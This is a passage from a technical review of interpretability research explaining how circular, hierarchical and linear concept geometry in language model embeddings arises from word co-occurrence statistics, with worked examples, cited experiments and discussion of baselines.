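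In a smaller test with all month pairs removed, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in the right order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words for their strong associations with particular months, so a random ten would probably do worse. The reconstruction error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words used.

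This experiment is cleaner than the one by Chiang and colleagues, who deleted sentences and retrained word2vec, but it also removes less information, because editing the table leaves the months' associations with all other words intact. Both experiments suggest that keeping a few related words from appearing together in training data would not remove the geometry of the concept they share.

### What distances along a curve mean

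If a concept lies on a curve, does the distance along the curve tell us how far apart two values of the concept are? Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a condition under which it does. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between any two, such as the angle between two hues on a colour wheel. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function of d². Close to zero this means

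cosine ≈ 1 − cd²

for some positive number c. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine, which is about 2cd². Two nearby representations are therefore √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is √(2c) times the length of the corresponding path in the concept. Straight-line distance has no such guarantee, since it cuts across the bends.

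Exponentially fading associations do not quite satisfy this condition, because at short range they fall in proportion to d instead of d². If a curve included all the resulting waves, its length would grow without limit as the number of words increased. Keeping only a few waves makes a closed curve smooth and restores the condition. This may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project representations onto a few dimensions before path lengths matched a simple notion of distance.

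They tested their theory on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text embedding model and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted around the year. The match for colours was weaker.

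The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

They chose the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had predicted the logarithm beforehand. If the uneven spacing is real, the symmetry for years is only approximate when distance is measured in calendar years. This problem would be harder for a concept like cruelty, which has no agreed scale to compare with the curve.

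### Whether models use the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned vectors, and looked for groups of similar vectors. They also described GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years as a circle, although the later symmetry theory predicts an open curve.

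Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Here is how many they answered correctly:

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Researchers tested whether the two better models used the circle by moving the hidden state for one day to another day's position on it and replacing the part outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire hidden state did. This is direct evidence that the position on the circle affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle, because the position might only identify the starting day.

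GPT-2 also has the circles, but it scores little better than guessing on the calculations. We would expect this if the shape comes from word statistics and a model can acquire it without learning to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues also saw hints that the circle represents continuous time. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the representation of Monday toward Sunday, and "very late" toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size to those of clock times.

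Gupta and colleagues then moved the representation of a day halfway toward the next one and asked the model to predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they pushed the representation by the same amount along a direction outside the circle, which they took from the difference between late and early times. The model therefore represents the time of day mainly in a direction outside the circle.

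They also found that small changes to the hidden state had less effect near the seven days than between them, so the days behaved more like seven separate states than points on a continuum. This is consistent with the symmetry theory, which predicts only where the seven words lie and does not cover the space between them. However, steering a model along a smooth curve drawn through known concepts may take it through states that have no clear meaning.

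## Why categories split from broad to narrow

A word like "owl" fits better in a tree than on a loop like the months or a map like cities, because every owl is a bird and every bird is an animal. WordNet, a hand-built database of English, links nouns by this "is a" relation. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart assume that the association between two nouns depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. Karkada and colleagues make the same assumption about months, but use the time between them instead of steps in a tree.

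On Wikipedia, the average entry of M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d. The fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d),

so each extra step divides the association by about 3.4.

### A tree of seven words

In Nava and Wyart's main example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The curve gives these associations:

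| Steps apart | Example | Association |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 |

The bird–fish contrast is the pattern with +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for every other word. Multiplying it by the full table gives 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". Every other word gets 0, because it is equally far from "bird" and "fish" and their contributions cancel. The result is 1.80 times the original pattern, so the contrast is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The contrast between "flower" and "tree" is also an eigenvector with this eigenvalue.

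For the broad split, give "animal" +1, "bird" and "fish" +0.87, "organism" 0, and the plant words the matching negative values. The result for "animal" is

1.967 + 2(0.87)(0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.87)(0.048) = 2.71,

and the other words also grow by a factor of 2.71. The whole table has seven eigenmodes:

| Eigenmode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
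| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| "Organism" against the four most specific words | 1.73 |
| "Animal", "flower" and "tree" against the other three below "organism" | 1.20 |
| "Plant" and "animal" against the levels above and below | 1.06 |

The plant–animal split has a higher eigenvalue than the bird–fish split because it separates six words instead of two. A higher eigenvalue does not mean that two particular words are further apart. "Bird" and "fish" are at ±0.95 on their own axis, while "bird" and "flower" are at only ±0.64 on the plant–animal axis.

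An embedding limited to two modes would put "bird" and "fish" at the same point. During training, a word2vec-like model learns the broader split first. Starting from a strength of 0.0001, it half-learns the plant–animal split at time 3.8 and the bird–fish split at time 5.4. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* also reports that its simplified next-word model learns broad categories faster than narrow ones.

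### Why the order holds for other trees

Nava and Wyart prove that the broad split comes first in any complete binary tree, provided association always falls with distance. Swapping the two branches below a fork changes no distances, so each eigenvector can either treat all words on a level alike or contrast the two sides of a single fork. The contrasts at one fork then reduce to a small table with one row for each level below it. For the bird–fish fork, this table is the single number 1.80. For the plant–animal fork it is

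| | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| Lower level | 0.74 | 2.11 |

The smaller fork's table is the top left corner of the larger fork's table. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, adding a row and the matching column to a symmetric table cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. Here the largest eigenvalue rises from 1.80 to 2.71.

The proof also covers trees with three or more branches at every fork, but not irregular trees such as WordNet. It orders only the strongest contrast at each fork. The contrast between general and specific words, at 1.73, nearly ties with the two narrow splits, so a little noise in the counts could mix them.

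### The test in word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns that have a clear main sense and are single tokens in the language model Gemma 2B. For each root word, they sampled up to 5,000 complete binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the root. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants.

The narrow splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and comparing eigenvectors one by one would be misleading. Nava and Wyart measured the overlap between the space spanned by the top k predicted eigenvectors and the space spanned by the model's top k. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5.

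Both the word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors scored well above a baseline that gives each position in the tree the vector of a random noun. They also beat a stricter baseline that keeps the tree's own 15 vectors but shuffles their positions. The word2vec result is less surprising, since Nava and Wyart computed those embeddings from the same table they used to fit the curve, but it shows that the average curve describes individual trees reasonably well. Gemma 2B learned its vectors by predicting the next token, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

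With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most of them beat the stricter baseline. The hidden states in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B also beat both baselines, but they matched the theory much less closely. The theory therefore describes the output layer best, possibly because each word there still has one fixed vector, as in word2vec.

### A child concept as its parent plus something new

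*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) had already explained hierarchical geometry by how adding concept vectors changes a model's output. Adding a vector for "animal" to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If it favoured mammals, the vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

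Adding a vector v changes the log-odds between two words by v · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)), according to the prediction formula. Adding the "animal" vector must not change the log-odds between two animal words, so all animal words have the same dot product with it. All other words share a lower dot product, which we can set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. These conditions give the vector a definite length as well as a direction.

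Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "bird" vector leaves a vector that favours birds over other animals. Since adding "animal" must not disturb that contrast, the two have to be at right angles:

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0.

A child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part of its own. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid, which is at right angles to the vector for "animal". These right angles depend on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors (rescale them to spread equally in all directions), and without this step the right angles disappear in Gemma 2B.

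One test of the idea used 593 noun categories from WordNet, with each category's vector fitted on 70% of its words. The vector's dot product with the remaining words was close to the predicted value, and its dot product with random words was close to zero. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06.

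The values behind that second average have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical mammal–reptile pair still changed by a factor of about three, up or down. The calculation also involves only the output vectors, so it does not test whether the layers below use the hierarchy.

### Right angles from word counts alone

Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' test to embeddings built only from the fitted curve. Each parent was again nearly perpendicular to the child's extra part.

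The seven-word tree shows how this can happen. Suppose each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so the "animal" category averages "animal", "bird" and "fish". The cosine between this vector and the extra part of "bird" is −0.04. One level up, the cosine between "organism" and the extra part of "animal" is −0.02. If we wrongly make "plant" the parent of "bird", the cosine is −0.56. The calculation does not involve changing one concept while leaving another alone.

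Part of the result is simple arithmetic. The differences between three vectors and their average always add up to zero, so the dot products of those differences with the average must also add up to zero. In this example, the dot products are −0.045 for "bird", −0.045 for "fish" and +0.090 for the word "animal". Each one is small because of the word statistics.

Park and colleagues' ideal requires exact right angles and doesn't predict which split should be strongest. The co-occurrence account predicts small deviations from right angles even without noise, and it ranks the splits by strength. Gemma 2B's output vectors fit the predicted order, which favours the view that the geometry comes from word statistics.

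A model may still use geometry that it got from word statistics. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for this in the intermediate layers. They included names that span several tokens, which Park and colleagues' method cannot handle. They fitted linear maps from a child such as "Osaka" to its parent "Japan", then tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy not used in the fitting. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of entities for which the maps picked the right parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations.

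Sakata and colleagues then edited the hidden states, for example subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". The new parent became more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the kind of entity, so these directions do affect the model's answers. They did not check whether the edits left everything else unchanged, which Park and colleagues' right angles are supposed to ensure.

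### Nonsense categories and a reply

A more basic objection is that the right angles may need no explanation. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which was posted on the forum LessWrong and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories with no real hierarchy, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". They also ran it on animal words whose unembedding vectors were random numbers. In both cases, the plots showed much the same right angles and polytopes as those for the original animal categories.

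High-dimensional space accounts for much of this. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is only 0.022 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors further toward right angles. Polytopes are even easier to get, since any four points not in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point with six letters whose vectors are all perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If the vectors have length one, the average of the three bleggs has a dot product of 1/3 with a, and its own squared length is also 1/3. The extra part of "lant" is therefore exactly perpendicular to "blegg", though both categories are made up. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this particular right angle, but Park and colleagues' own scaling gives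 the average.)

The critics also expected words for joy to score negative on the axis for sadness, since the two are opposites, but the words scored around zero. Kiho Park replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that the plot of these scores did not use a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine similarity with the sadness vector was 0.22. A positive value makes sense if joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion and their vectors share a component for emotion. Separating joy from sadness would require using the difference between their vectors.

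Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised paper with several. One baseline replaces each parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. This is a weak test because unrelated vectors don't give zero, so it shows only that a child resembles its real parent more than a random category. For example, if a child and a false parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the false parent and the child minus the false parent is −0.71.

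In a more revealing test, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. The right angles remained, as the critics' argument implies, because every word in the child category is also in the parent category. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

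A rough calculation with averages of unrelated vectors gives a similar figure. If the child has half of its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.24, and if it has a quarter, about −0.16. Real animal words, by contrast, share a component, so different samples of them have nearly the same average.

Random vectors fail this last baseline, which answers the claim that the whole result is trivial. But the baseline detects that words in a category resemble each other and that small groups of similar words sit inside larger ones, and co-occurrence produces both patterns too. The critics called the new controls much better but remained concerned about what the method means for steering.

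The polytopes are weaker evidence. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also found polytopes, although their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. So only the size of a polytope, and not its existence, could be evidence.

### What a baseline has to rule out

The minimum baseline is a set of random vectors with the same whitening, number of dimensions and category sizes as the real ones. It shows which patterns come from the method alone. If the real vectors all point in similar directions, the random ones must too, because *Context Is King* (2026) warns that even unstructured vectors inside a narrow cone can appear to match a predicted pattern.

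Shuffling the labels can break the link between meaning and position while keeping the real vectors, but overlap between categories can survive the shuffle, as it did in Park and colleagues' first comparison. Different forms of a word cause a related problem. Park and colleagues' categories include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" in one part and "Dog" in the other. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested probes for 35 WordNet categories on the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 87% to 84%, so little of the accuracy came from having forms of the same word on both sides.

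Shuffling words across the whole tree also mixes general words with specific ones, so a model could beat this baseline by representing how specific a word is, without representing which branch it belongs to. Shuffling words only within their own level tests whether the model represents the branches. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) used a baseline that preserves levels to test models that place images and text in hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to trees. None of the released models passed on a standard two-level hierarchy of image categories, even though raw scores can make such models look hierarchical.

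A shuffle test on a small tree can provide only limited evidence. Seven words have 5,040 possible orders, but swapping the branches at the three forks gives eight orders that fit the organism tree equally well, so a random shuffle will produce a perfect match once in 630 tries on average. A researcher who searched through thousands of trees could easily find a perfect match by chance. Nava and Wyart sample many examples instead of relying on a well-chosen one.

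A hierarchy that passes all these tests is really present in the vectors, but it may still come from word statistics. To claim that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, one must also show that a baseline built from word statistics, like the one Barenholtz used for maps, doesn't reproduce the hierarchy. Park and colleagues' right angles fail this test because the fitted curve reproduces them.

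## From pairs of words to whole contexts

The months, maps and trees all came from tables of word pairs. A transformer predicts each token from everything before it, so the corresponding table has a row for every context and a column for every token. Much of the theory also applies to this larger table, but applying it is difficult because most contexts never occur twice.

### A table of contexts and tokens

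Suppose context x occurs N(x) times in the training text, and token y comes next in a fraction P(y | x) of those cases. If the model gives y the probability Q(y | x), training increases the sum of

N(x) P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

over all contexts and tokens. Raising the logit of y in context x changes this sum at the rate N(x) × [P(y | x) − Q(y | x)], which is zero when the prediction equals the observed frequency. Taking logarithms of the prediction formula then gives

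h(x) · u(y) = log P(y | x) + a(x),

where a(x) is the same for every token and has no effect on the probabilities. If "king" follows "Long live the" 60% of the time and "queen" 30%, the logit of "king" should be log 2 = 0.69 higher.

The hidden states and unembedding vectors therefore factorize a table of log-probabilities, much as word2vec's two sets of vectors factorize a table of PMI. The tables are closely related, because

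log P(y | x) = PMI(x, y) + log P(y),

with the PMI now between a whole context and a token. GloVe's bias terms can absorb the frequency term log P(y). A transformer without output biases has to fit it into the dot products, for instance through a component that all hidden states share.

In word2vec, each vector can move independently. A transformer computes all its hidden states with the same layers, so adjusting one changes others. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, remove this complication by assuming that the network is flexible enough to give each distinct context any hidden state. Training then reduces to choosing one free vector per context and one per token. They add a small penalty on the vectors' squared lengths and study the solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. They use this limit as a stand-in for very long training.

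### Tokens that never follow

Most tokens never follow a given context, so most cells of the table contain log 0. In the free-vector model, the logits split into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the odds among the tokens that do follow the context. The other grows without limit, raising the logits of those tokens above the rest, and eventually dominates the geometry. This second part depends only on which tokens follow which contexts, not on how often they do.

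To approximate the growing part, Zhao and colleagues put a 1 in each cell where the token follows the context and a 0 elsewhere, then subtract each context's average. Here is a small invented table for sentences of the form "The organism that … is the":

| Context | dog | shark | tulip | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a brain | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| has roots | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| has fur | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
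| has gills | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| has petals | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| has acorns | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The approximation is exact for this table, according to a test that Zhao and colleagues give. They conjecture that it is close for less regular tables.

Contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore end up with parallel hidden states. Suppose "has a brain" leads to "dog" 90% of the time and "shark" 10%, while "has teeth" has the opposite percentages. The log-odds of "dog" over "shark" stay at +2.2 and −2.2 as the animals' average lead over the plants grows, but the cosine between the two contexts' rows of logits rises from 0.74 when that lead is 4 logits to 0.99 when it is 20. The hidden states for a context that nearly always leads to "kind" and one that nearly always leads to "cruel" would likewise become parallel if both words occasionally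 followed each context.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer on about 400 distinct contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, until its loss was almost the lowest possible for that data. The cosines between its hidden states closely resembled the predicted pattern. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had nearly parallel hidden states, because similar words follow both.

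The theorems apply only when a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens and has been trained to the lowest possible loss. The test model met the first condition, with 128 dimensions for 104 tokens, but Llama-2 7B doesn't, with 4,096 dimensions for 32,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current large models don't meet the second condition. Real models may therefore retain much more information about frequencies in the directions of their hidden states.

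### What the singular vectors describe

The rows and columns of this table stand for different things, so each SVD pattern has two singular vectors, one for tokens and one for contexts. Each pattern also has a strength, called the singular value. In the organism table, the strongest pattern has a singular value of 1.73. Its token vector separates "dog" and "shark" (+0.5 each) from "tulip" and "oak" (−0.5 each). Its context vector assigns +0.58 to "has a brain", +0.29 each to "has fur" and "has gills", and the matching negative values to the plant contexts.

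The other two patterns have a singular value of 1. One pairs the contrast between "dog" and "shark" with the contrast between "has fur" and "has gills", and the other does the same for the two plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyzed a larger version of this example in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (2025). In that version, the first pattern separated plants from animals, and the second mostly separated mammals from other animals.

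With a square loss and small initial parameters, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the narrow contrasts in the organism table take 1.73 times as long to learn as the broad one. There is no such theorem for the loss that language models use. However, a two-layer transformer trained with that loss on the larger example learned to separate animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, and learned finer categories such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th. *The implicit geometry of language* (Zhao, 2025) reports that changing the weights in the loss can make the singular values more equal, so that the model learns rare categories sooner.

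In natural text, single patterns are usually hard to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis got clearer groups by combining the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns. Words that shared a combination formed groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Contexts also shared combinations with the words they matched. Those containing "want to" or "like to" matched infinitives, and those containing "was so" or "was very" matched adjectives. Most of the groups they found in small corpora were grammatical, which they attribute to the small samples and short contexts.

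### Deriving concept directions from concepts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis start from the table and look for concepts in it. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) instead assume that concepts produce the text, and derive the geometry from that assumption. In their model, each token is a list of yes-or-no concepts, much like the words in Korchinski and colleagues' attribute model. A context determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

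If gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right odds, then in any context x that leaves gender open,

h(x) · [u(queen) − u(king)] = h(x) · [u(woman) − u(man)].

The two differences are therefore the same, except for any component perpendicular to the hidden states of all such contexts. This is close to Pennington and colleagues' ratio condition, with whole contexts in place of neighbouring words.

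The remaining contexts do settle gender. After "She rules the kingdom, so she is the", the probability of "king" is close to zero, and the log-odds have no finite target. Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent, which improves a model through small steps that reduce its error, can make the differences parallel in these contexts too, without any condition on the odds.

Let v be the difference u(queen) − u(king), and let h_f and h_m be the hidden states for two contexts that settle only that the person is female or male. The part of the loss that they study is

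exp(−h_f · v) + exp(h_m · v).

The loss keeps falling as v gets longer, so v never stops growing. Its direction approaches the one that separates the two hidden states, h_f and h_m, by the widest margin, and that direction depends only on those two states. "Woman" minus "man" has a loss of the same form, so its direction approaches the same one.

For example, let h_f = (1, 0.5) and h_m = (−1, 0.5), and suppose the two differences start out opposite, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent increases the first coordinate of both and moves the second toward zero. When they reach (4, 0.38) and (4, −0.38), the cosine between them has risen from −1 to 0.98.

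If training also updates the hidden states, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and equal in length, h_f − h_m lines up with the same direction. Adding a multiple of the unembedding difference to a hidden state would then steer the concept, and the same vector would work as a probe for it.

These theorems cover only a fragment of training, with two contexts per concept and a token for every combination of concepts. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues trained models on the full set of conditional probabilities for three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, so the geometry does not require independent concepts. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the cosine in real networks often levels off well below 1. The limit that gradient descent approaches in the fragment therefore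 can't fully explain the geometry of real networks.

The model also explains why the directions for unrelated concepts can be at right angles. If royalty and gender are unrelated, learning that someone is royal should not change the odds of a female word over a male one. The change this causes in the hidden state must then have a dot product of zero with the unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king". If each concept also has the same direction in the hidden states as in the unembedding vectors, the unembedding directions for royalty and gender are at right angles.

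### Choosing a dot product

Describing concepts as perpendicular raises the earlier problem that a model's predictions do not fix the angles between its unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles in a way that makes "causally separable" concepts perpendicular, meaning concepts that can each vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but the English–French and English–Russian contrasts do not.

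Suppose the unembedding vectors are (−2, −1) for "king", (0, −1) for "queen", (0, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Switching gender always adds (2, 0), and switching language always adds (2, 2). Both concepts have perfectly consistent directions, but the ordinary cosine between them is 0.71. If we steer toward "female" by adding half of the gender difference to the hidden state, we also make French more likely:

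| Vector added to the hidden state | Change in log-odds, "queen" over "king" | Change in log-odds, "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| (1, −1) | +2 | 0 |

To find the second vector, Park and colleagues use Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they spread in each direction. Their "causal inner product" replaces the ordinary dot product of two differences v and w with

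vᵀ Σ⁻¹ w.

Here it is zero for gender and language. Multiplying the gender difference (2, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2), which is twice the steering vector in the second row. Multiplying every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then using ordinary dot products is equivalent. This multiplication is the whitening step in the tests of hierarchical geometry.

The method assumes that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that the word is French, for instance, should barely help us guess its gender. If we remove "reine" from the example and keep the other three vectors unchanged, the two concepts become correlated and their whitened cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the method to study how models represent languages, and treats near-zero cosines as a sign of approximate separability. A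 cosine far from zero could mean that the vocabulary is unbalanced rather than that the concepts are inseparable.

Even when the assumption holds, requiring right angles leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and take the simplest option. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that whitening pushes even random vectors toward right angles, so perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that this choice was correct. Park and colleagues also apply the method only to the final layer.

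The training procedure can still determine the angles. In the free-vector model, the penalty on squared lengths is smallest when the hidden states and the unembedding vectors share each pattern's strength equally, which fixes the angles in both sets. Yao and colleagues accept that such angles are facts about a particular trained model. They argue that a researcher who wants to claim anything more general has to show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

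Parallel differences are more reliable, because parallel vectors stay parallel however we stretch or shear the space. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem about models that make identical predictions. Under certain conditions, such linear properties hold in all of these models or in none.

### When every context is unique

The organism table has structure because some contexts share possible next tokens. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences, so a long context almost never occurs twice in the training text, and only one token follows it there.

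If we delete "has a brain" and "has roots" from the organism table, every remaining context has a single next token. The three remaining patterns are then equally strong, and the cosine between any two tokens is −1/3. "Dog" is now as far from "shark" as from "tulip". Papyan and colleagues observed this arrangement in image classifiers in 2020 and called it neural collapse. After long training on equally common labels, all images with the same label have nearly the same representation, and the labels are equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. If some labels are more common than others, the distances vary with the labels' frequencies, not their meanings.

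Language models do learn that dogs are more like sharks than like tulips. To study how this could happen, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026, *Structure Before Collapse*) trained transformers on three toy languages in which every context has exactly one possible next token.

In the simplest language, a context consists of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". The correct next token names the combination of colour and shape, for example "red circle". There are two colours, four shapes and 800 contexts. Each combination is a separate token, so as labels, "red circle" and "red square" are no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star".

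The researchers compared the dot products between hidden states with two possible patterns. One counts the attributes that two contexts share, and the other records only whether they have the same label. Early in training, the hidden states followed the first pattern, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. After 10,000 passes through the data, they had moved toward the second. The larger models matched the first pattern most closely early on and the second most closely later, so the early structure was not a result of having too few dimensions.

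The second language has simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object. In the third, brackets mark a tree, and a word's position in the tree decides whether it determines the class of the next token. The structure again appeared early and weakened later, but in the third language it was still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

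The free-vector model can't reproduce the early phase because it ignores the words that contexts contain and treats the contexts as unrelated. In a real network, "dark red" has one input vector that many contexts share. Training on a dark red circle pushes this vector toward the output "red circle", and training on a dark red square pushes it toward "red square". Contexts that contain "dark red" therefore start to resemble each other even though their labels differ.

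Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a simpler model, which adds up the input vectors of a context's words and rescales the sum to length one. They prove that under certain starting conditions, the first training step moves the representations toward the pattern of shared attributes, and that the model's optimal solution is the collapsed one. Without the rescaling, the model keeps the structure. So the transition requires neither attention nor many layers, but whether the structure eventually disappears depends on the network's details.

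### How much shared structure survives

Yang and colleagues' solvable linear network also gives a formula for where the cosine between the shape directions for red and blue objects ends up. Let ν be the strength of the mode that reverses with colour, divided by the strength of the mode that both colours share. If ν is ν_x in the inputs and ν_y in the targets that the network learns to produce, the final cosine is

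(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If the targets give shape and colour as two separate yes-or-no answers, ν_y is 0 and the cosine reaches 1. If each combination has its own label, as in the toy language of coloured shapes, ν_y is 1 and the final cosine depends on the inputs. With ν_x = 0.04, the cosine is 0.92 in the inputs and ends at 0.67 in the network.

Adding layers moves the result toward the targets. If the layers all grow at the same rate, the final cosine for a network with L hidden layers satisfies

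artanh(final cosine) = [artanh(input cosine) + L × artanh(target cosine)] / (L + 1),

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. With separate labels for each combination, the target cosine is 0. The final cosine is then 0.67 with one hidden layer but only 0.16 with nine. Within the nine-layer network, the third layer still has a cosine of 0.81.

This agrees with two findings from the toy languages, although the formula comes from a linear network with a square loss. Larger transformers lost more of the shared structure, and the structure tended to stay visible in earlier layers after it had weakened near the output. A researcher looking for a concept that applies across many situations may therefore have more success in a network's middle layers than in its last ones.

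Depth has the opposite effect when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Small image-recognition networks trained on such targets developed more consistent directions when they had more layers. In next-token prediction, the targets are noisy because each is a single draw from many possible continuations, but Yang and colleagues suggest that strong structure in the inputs can compensate. They find that in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, the outcome depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in linear networks. They conjecture that this helps explain why similar functions work well in language models.

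These results don't show which phase a large language model is in. The toy models saw the same 800 to 10,000 examples thousands of times, whereas a large model sees most of its training text about once. Its training may therefore end while the shared structure is still strong, though Zhao and colleagues leave this question open. Collapse might not occur at all if the examples keep changing.

Short contexts are another possible source of structure. The first few tokens of a document form contexts that do repeat, with many different continuations, so the original table still applies to them. The model might learn similarities from these contexts and use them in longer ones, or short contexts might be too small a share of the training data to matter. Zhao and colleagues propose experiments that control how often contexts repeat, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

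## How many concepts share few dimensions

A fixed vector has to represent all of a word's senses, which distorted the vector for "May". Models also represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the vectors for different concepts have to overlap. In both cases, a researcher has a sum of vectors and wants to know which vectors were added.

### Word senses as a weighted sum

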